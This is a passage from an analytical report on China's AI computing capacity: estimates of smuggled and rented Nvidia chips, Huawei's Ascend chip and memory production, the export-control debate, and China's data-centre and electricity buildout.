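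Sales rose after Kessler spoke. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, or 9% of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, and says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD says it complies with export law. The number of MI325Xs it delivered is not public.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

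Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch combined two separate estimates.

One estimate, by Epoch, starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate customers, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up because investigators miss many cases.

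Epoch's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that it assumes investigators find. Two cases supply nearly 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch assumes that between half and all of them reached China. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, the Singapore company, cannot account for another 111,000, of which Epoch assumes that between none and all reached China. In a rough calculation, taking the midpoints of these ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000. Epoch's full model, which draws each input at random from a range, gives a median of 530,000.

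The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch bases it partly on its estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). In the rough sum above, a detection rate of 10% would put the total at 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would put it at 190,000. Epoch's own range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The report is also inconsistent about the rate's upper end, giving 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

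Epoch's other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the probable number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use the open market. The median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Other estimates rely on much of the same evidence, so they are not independent confirmation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch took parts of its seller estimate from the same CNAS work. A single case can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public.

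Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records and concluded that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching Chinese users.

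### Megaspeed, and the denials

Megaspeed rents out computing power and was a large Nvidia customer. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia's own inspectors counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 raised suspicion about Megaspeed, but it doesn't show where those chips are.

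The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of the Nvidia processor shipments that Megaspeed arranged at $7.5 billion or more. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into whether the processors ended up in China. Megaspeed is also on the Entity List, but neither the listing nor the investigation is a finding of guilt.

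The commentary also describes Megaspeed's chief executive as an alleged Chinese spy. In testimony prepared for Congress, Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November, said he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset. He said American officials had never given him a defensive briefing about her, and that he didn't believe he had ever passed on confidential information. He also testified that Nvidia broke no trade laws.

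Huang has also said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track, Quartz reports. Kessler told lawmakers the opposite: "It's happening. It's a fact." Nvidia's spokesman was more moderate in The Spectator, calling diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia won't service or support the machines. The lack of support may make smuggled chips less valuable, particularly in large clusters, where parts fail often. ChinaTalk does not settle how well other engineers can repair them.

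The extent of the Chinese state's involvement in smuggling is even less clear. The same commentary cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has formally made evading the controls on AI technology a national priority. If so, smuggling would have official backing as well as a profit motive. But the reported priority does not show how many chips the ministry has obtained, and none of the estimates above includes a separate figure for the ministry.

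### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips may be the largest source and are the hardest to count, because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk listed known data-centre projects, mainly in South-East Asia, estimated a range for each, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

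*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is the roughly 16 million owned by the main American cloud companies, minus what American AI developers rent. To reach that limit, Chinese companies would have to be renting nearly all the rest, which is hard to believe when so many other customers want the same chips.

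The Institute for Progress estimate is close to ChinaTalk's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives the Institute's figures as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total in October 2026, of which about 1 million (22%) were rented abroad. Others have rounded this share to a quarter.

Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the cluster, so their distance from the engineers matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asia, according to the commentary on Megaspeed. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

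Washington may have tolerated the rentals deliberately. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) suggests that the rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business with American suppliers and preserved leverage for later use. By August 2026 that tolerance was fading. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS had begun mapping the rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

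The market tightened before BIS issued its rule. Chinese companies hurried to secure computing capacity abroad (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026). Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's newer B300 chips rose to $2.8 million, so smugglers were evidently not meeting demand.

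### Do the estimates fit together?

Epoch's one-third share for smuggling and the Institute for Progress's one-quarter share for rental cannot be added together, because they are shares of different totals at different dates.

Epoch's smuggling report doesn't state a total for China's computing power, but its figures imply about 1.9 to 2 million H100-equivalents. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the total, the total is about 2 million. Epoch also says that 300,000 would be a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which puts those two sources at about 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 gives 1.86 million, of which smuggled chips are 35%. Both totals exclude chips rented abroad, which Epoch says its estimate also leaves out.

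| Estimate | Date of stock | Total | Rented chips counted? | Smuggled share | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 1.9 to 2 million (implied) | No | About 35% | None |
| ChinaTalk | About end of 2025 | 2.8 million | Yes | 16% | 36% |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | Yes | Not in the summary | 22% |

Adding ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented chips to Epoch's total gives 2.9 million, close to ChinaTalk's own figure. Smuggled chips make up 23% of this combined total. When both estimates include rented chips, smuggling supplied between a sixth and a quarter of the computing power available to China at the end of 2025, and rental supplied somewhat more than a third.

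An official speech put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader of ChinaTalk's article who found it on a government website. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, the usual basis for Chinese statistics. The official figure would therefore equal about 1.6 million H100s, slightly below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China.

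The Institute for Progress total is harder to reconcile with the others. Excluding rented chips, it is 3.6 million, twice ChinaTalk's figure for about ten months earlier. If both figures are right, China would have had to add as much computing power in 2026 as in all previous years combined, even though most of the licensed H200s had not been delivered. Some of that growth may be real, but differences in method probably explain part of the gap.

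Estimates of China's share of world computing power vary for similar reasons. Epoch puts the share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch counts worldwide.

### What the November 2026 rule could remove

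If Chinese companies lost every chip they rent abroad, their total would fall by 36% on ChinaTalk's figures and by 22% on the Institute for Progress's. The new licence requirement will remove less than that, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule has exemptions. The threat of losing future supplies also matters less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

The threshold itself exempts little of this capacity, because keeping a million H100-equivalents under the limit of about 760 per data centre would require more than 1,300 sites.

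New capacity is more exposed because suppliers still have to ship the chips. Before BIS issued the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with rented capacity growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. If the rule stopped that growth but left existing rentals alone, the total would be 7 million, a fifth lower. If it also ended existing rentals, the total would be 6 million. Chinese companies would then have more reason to turn to smugglers, as Epoch thinks they did after Washington restricted the H20 in 2025. They could also replace about half of the lost growth with chips that BIS has already approved, if Nvidia and AMD shipped them and Beijing allowed their import.

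## Can Chinese chips, linked in large numbers, replace the restricted ones?

If Washington manages to cut off rented and smuggled chips, Chinese companies will depend mostly on chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's chips already run commercial models for large numbers of users. But the 2026 output will provide only about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship this year, and linking the chips into larger systems doesn't raise that total. That output would still almost double the stock of Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk estimated for the end of 2025.

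### How factories make an advanced chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and builds circuits on it in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add new material. The factory cuts the finished wafer into rectangles called dies, and a packaging company mounts the working dies beside their memory.

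Smaller transistors let a designer fit more computing into the same area, and their size depends largely on the lithography machine. The best machines, which ASML can't sell to China, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. To print details finer than one DUV exposure allows, SMIC splits a layer's pattern into several parts and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a risk of misaligning the parts.

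This technique, multipatterning, has taken SMIC further than many expected in 2022. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, and TSMC is improving too, so Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly a two-to-one lead in density until 2030.

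China is trying to build its own lithography machines. SMIC tested a Chinese DUV machine in September 2025, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) mentions reports of partly finished EUV prototypes, which are probably far from reliable. For now SMIC has to rely on the foreign machines it already owns. American Affairs describes pressure on the company to push its ASML machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's designs, often with low and inconsistent yields.

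Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%. With the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12%.

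The same formula may explain why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller computing dies. It has two of about 400 square millimetres each, down from two of about 665 in its predecessor, the 910C. SMIC's real yields are secret, but at the defect density in Epoch's example, yield would rise from about 18% to 35%, so nearly twice as much of each wafer would be usable. The smaller dies leave less room for computing circuits on each chip.

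The teardown firm TechInsights concluded in March, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), that the N+3 process worked for phone processors but that low yields would rule it out for data-centre AI chips. Epoch says Huawei makes the 950 on N+3 and expects more than a million of them this year, so TechInsights appears to have been too pessimistic. But its concern about yield still has some support. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many versions of the 950, with different numbers of computing cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory rather than throwing them away.

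### Memory is the tighter limit

Stacking the dies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is difficult, and in September 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as Huawei's main bottleneck. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign stacks before the American memory controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of these this year.

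Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 output from how many chips each source of memory could equip. The last column below applies Epoch's conversion method to each type of chip, using a 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion operations a second for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
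| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

More than two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign HBM, and Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh. Epoch's smuggling figure is a rough guess based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Epoch also thinks the memory in the 950PR resembles the cheaper memory used in phones, but Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, describe its memory as HBM. If they are right, China can make more HBM than Epoch assumes.

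Most Chinese HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CEIAS places the company three to four years behind the world's leaders. Money is unlikely to be its main problem, since it reportedly raised $8.6 billion in a July share sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). CXMT is not on the Entity List, so it can still buy some American chipmaking machines.

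Epoch calculates that even with this growth, Chinese HBM alone would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Under much more optimistic assumptions for 2030, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

Other Chinese designers compete for the same wafers and memory. Bloomberg reported last December that Cambricon, which CEIAS ranks second to Huawei, planned to make about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published in 2025, estimated that Huawei had access to up to 70% of SMIC's capacity, leaving the rest to its rivals.

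### What linking more chips buys

Huawei makes up for weak chips by joining more of them with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, mainly through optical cables. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables. The comparison below uses the GB200 version of the NVL72. The speeds and memory sizes come from published specifications, and the electricity figures are 2025 estimates by SemiAnalysis.

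| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing power, 16-bit (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Electricity (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per petaflop | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The Huawei system does 1.7 times as much computing on 16-bit numbers as the other system, and it can hold a much larger model in memory. But it uses more than five times as many chips, and each unit of computing takes 2.3 times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei's customers can probably accept the higher consumption.

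Comparing the systems on 16-bit numbers also favours Huawei. Developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and which modern chips process faster. The single Nvidia rack is ahead on 8-bit floating-point work, because its speed doubles to about 360 petaflops while the 910C has no built-in support for that format.

The Ascend 950 adds this support, and Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 of them in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026. Each 950 can do 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, so the full system could do about 16,400. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 petaflops per chip, so about 1,200 of them, or 17 racks, would match it. The comparison favors Nvidia because its newest chips perform best on 4-bit numbers, but it still gives some idea of how much hardware Huawei needs.

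Systems of this size are also hard to use efficiently. In an NVL72, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. Epoch AI explains that Huawei achieved this with 384 chips, at a lower speed per chip, but can't with 8,192. The SuperPoD links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data passing between distant chips shares connections with other traffic. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it more slowly.

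Engineers can reduce the delay by placing the parts of a model that exchange the most data close together. This works fairly well for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised parts and send each piece of text to only a few of them, mostly in very small messages. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the full system performs.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip failed once in five years on average, one of the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips would fail about every five hours, while a group of 1,200 would have a failure every day and a half. The optical modules and switches that connect the chips can fail too.

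Linking chips can't relieve a shortage of them. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill about 180 SuperPoDs, and the total would be 880,000 H100-equivalents however the chips were arranged. Huawei can make up for poor efficiency by using more electricity, but when a customer needs five Ascends to do the work of one Nvidia chip, there are five fewer for everyone else.

This matters more for China's total than for any single favoured customer. The training run described earlier takes 10,000 H100s about 17 days. An Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so finishing the same job in the same time would take about 20,000 of them if they ran as efficiently. That is less than 2% of the 950s that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Beijing could probably supply that many to the PLA or one of its contractors if it wanted to, although using them would be a separate problem.

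### Running models, and training them

Chinese chips are now good enough to run popular models at scale. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. During a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer, and the model generated about 138 tokens a second for each user after that.

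The wait was short even though requests in this sample averaged about 98,000 tokens. This is mostly due to caching, which means saving the results for text that the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives the share of cached text as 97.2%, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip could handle about 26,000 uncached tokens a second, so a single chip would have needed nearly four seconds for a request of this length with nothing cached. Users who mostly submit new material would therefore wait longer.

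DeepSeek also calculated that each chip could earn about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch assumes this version of the 950 costs about $20,000. At full load around the clock, the chip would earn that back in about seven weeks, not counting electricity, staff or the rest of the server. The hourly figure is DeepSeek's own estimate for its own model, but it suggests that running models on Huawei chips makes commercial sense.

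Huawei designed the 950 for this kind of work. A language model runs in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the chip processes the user's text all at once, which mainly takes computing speed. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read a large amount of data from memory for each one. The 950PR, with slower memory, is meant for prefill. The 950DT has more memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, half the rate of Nvidia's B300. At the prices Epoch assumes, the 950DT also costs half as much as the B300, so it offers the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 does more than three times as much computing per dollar.

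Training requires more of the hardware than inference does. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and exchange results after every adjustment to the model, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. When a chip fails during inference, the operator can usually send its requests to another server. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

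Software was a large part of the problem. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which they have tested and refined over nearly two decades. Huawei released its own platform, CANN, in 2018. According to MERICS, Huawei's chips still often crashed at random in 2025, and a model written for one Ascend chip could need major changes to run on the next. The 950 may be easier to program, because Huawei gave it hardware support for the way CUDA programs divide up their work.

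Analysts disagree about how much CANN has improved since then. Epoch puts it years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's system "already mature and well developed", based partly on tests of the chip and on six software packages that DeepSeek adapted for Ascend in September 2026. Both may be right, but for different users. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers and can write its own low-level code, but a smaller company or a military laboratory may find the same chip much harder to use.

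Large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 Ascend chips, though it had the advantage of having designed the chips itself. The finance company Ant Group says it has trained models on Chinese chips for 20% less than on Nvidia's, according to the MERICS timeline. But CEIAS finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, and some go to great lengths to get them. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably for training. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be running mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, which would be a much better test of whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's.

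### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei intends to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations. SMIC's process won't improve nearly that fast, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Nvidia is doing the same with better dies. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI has similar figures and expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024, which would keep Huawei about four years behind.

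Huawei is developing LogicFolding, which stacks computing dies to fit more transistors into the same area. The company reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. A large AI chip will be much harder to make this way. If a stack needs two good dies and the factory can't test them beforehand, about half the stacks would work for the phone chip in Epoch's yield example, but only about one in 70 for an 800-square-millimetre AI die. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

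### Have the controls backfired?

Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that Washington has helped create the competitor it feared. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's AI chips while they could buy them freely, so Huawei had few demanding customers for its own. The controls then forced some of those developers to work with Huawei, buy its chips and help fix its software. Another part of the critics' case, according to Rhodium Group, is that tighter controls give up a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power.

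Sales figures fit this account. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20s in China, while Huawei sold only about 200,000 AI chips, at lower prices, according to MERICS. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Huawei made about 800,000 chips that year. The partnership with DeepSeek also fits. Shan and Patel explain that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove what its chips can do. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网科技 that working with Chinese chip makers such as Ascend was one of the company's priorities for 2026 (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026). The article traces the industry's change of outlook to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

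Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the October 2022 export controls. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2014 policy that aimed to make China a world leader in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The state set up a national chip fund the same year. Its first two rounds, both before the controls, came to 343 billion yuan, and a third round in 2024 added 340 billion. Huawei also introduced an AI chip for servers in 2018, before Washington blacklisted the company. The controls seem to have made Beijing spend faster on a goal it already had.

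Supporters of the controls also argue that a protected market is of limited use to a company that can't make enough chips to supply it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that American rules stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories such as TSMC's, while restrictions on chipmaking machines hold back the factories in China. Huawei can use extra revenue to hire engineers and improve its software, but not to buy an EUV machine. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* suggests that, without the controls, China might have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. It quotes a Tencent executive who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's "most severe problem".

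Gaps in the machine controls weaken this reply somewhat. The strictest American rules on chipmaking equipment apply to only 16 named Chinese organisations, and some factories linked to Huawei are not on the Entity List. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of equipment to SMIC. Export controls are also only one reason that Chinese companies are short of computing power. In testimony to the House of Representatives, the China specialist Kyle Chan named limited capital as another, particularly for start-ups.

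Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases in 2025 and its delays over the H200 in 2026 are awkward for both sides of the debate over export controls. Critics of the controls can say that Washington taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Supporters can answer that Beijing would now protect Huawei whatever Washington did, so lifting the controls would not bring back the old dependence. The licence applications showed that Chinese companies still wanted the chips. If Beijing turned them away anyway, it must think it can tolerate the delay, which suggests the shortage is less damaging than supporters of the controls sometimes imply.

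Supporters and critics of the export controls are partly measuring different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in computing power for AI, not by whether China develops a chip industry. By that standard they are working for now, because Huawei, despite its rapid growth, still produces a tiny fraction of Nvidia's output. The argument that the controls have backfired is strongest in software, where DeepSeek's engineers are removing one of the main reasons to prefer Nvidia. Better software can spread to every Ascend chip that Huawei makes, and restrictions on chipmaking machines cannot prevent this. Whether the controls will look as effective in the 2030s depends largely on Chinese memory and lithography, and nobody can yet show how fast either would have developed without the controls.

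Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security risks of trade with China. On 18 November 2026, the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) called the computing gap "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips", as quoted in Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). The commission found that China still trails in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking machines and software. It also found that the PLA wants Nvidia's chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The PLA would have less reason to seek them if Huawei's and Cambricon's chips were as good.

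## What does China's spending on data centres and electricity buy?

China builds data centres quickly and has more than enough electricity to run them, but it doesn't have enough AI chips to fill them. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. The spending has given China the space and power to add more chips, and cheap electricity lets it use inefficient ones, but the value of both depends on how many chips it can get.

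### Moving the computing to the electricity

Most of China's internet companies and their customers are in the east, where land and power are expensive. The north and west have wind, sun, coal and empty land. In 2021 the government launched East Data, West Compute, a programme that encourages companies to build data centres inland and send data there by fibre-optic cable. It named eight regions as national computing hubs, containing ten clusters of data centres. Half of the hubs are in poorer inland regions such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou.

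Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The city is 350 kilometres from Beijing, so data takes about 4 milliseconds to get there, and its average temperature of 4.3°C helps with cooling. An Alibaba Cloud manager told Caixin that training is moving west for cheap power while inference is moving east to be near users. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level two years earlier and about a sixth of the national total.

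In April 2026 Beijing went further and made computing one of its "Six Networks", alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. It wants businesses to be able to buy computing power from anywhere in the country, much as they buy electricity. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a national platform is connecting 31 provincial-level regions and already has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. Xinhua puts China's AI computing capacity in June at 2,185 exaflops (2.185 million petaflops), up 177% in a year. If that figure uses the usual 16-bit basis, it equals about 2.2 million H100s.

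Computing power is harder to pool than electricity. Electricity from Xinjiang and Guangdong is interchangeable, but a program written for Nvidia chips won't run on Huawei's without changes. Training an AI model also needs links between chips that are much faster than any cable between cities, so although the network can send a job to whichever data centre has room for it, it can't easily combine ten small clusters into one large one.

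### Who pays, and how much is new

The $295 billion figure that many news reports quoted in 2026 comes from Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (9 June 2026). Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. China would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State telecom companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

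The total leaves out what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. Bloomberg's sources stressed that discussions were at an early stage.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same total 18 months earlier. Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, reported that in January 2025 officials expected "data infrastructure" to attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. But the guidelines they were presenting, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, mostly concern a national catalogue of public, corporate and personal data. The plan Bloomberg describes has a narrower purpose, public funding and a quota for Chinese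 technology. Those features look new, though it's unclear how much of the 2 trillion yuan is extra spending.

Officials have since announced larger totals. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry announced 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, which also includes telecommunications, and set a target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That target is about four and a half times the capacity in June 2026. The investment totals overlap, so adding them would count many data centres twice.

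Private companies already do much of the building. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Bloomberg has reported that ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion, nearly a quarter of the state plan's five-year total. Some projects mix public and private money. Quartz (2026) describes one, a centre in Guangdong that Alibaba and China Telecom opened with 10,000 of Alibaba's own chips. Local governments offer incentives, often cheap land and power, and some have built centres themselves. The state chip fund instead finances companies that make chips and chipmaking machines.

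Even 4 trillion yuan averages only about $118 billion a year. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023.

### Plenty of power, at a low price

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). That year it added more than three times France's generating capacity. The current five-year plan calls for another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. State Grid, which serves most of the country, said in January 2026 that it would invest 4 trillion yuan over the same five years, about 40% more than in the previous five.

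Caixin gives a forecast that China's data centres will use 700 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, only 5.3% of national demand. Rhodium calculates that by then China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with American hardware, more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. Much of the electricity could come from existing coal plants, most of which run less than half the time. With Huawei's systems, which use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work, 280 gigawatts would do only as much computing as 110 gigawatts with Nvidia's. Rhodium still concludes that electricity doesn't constrain Chinese AI.

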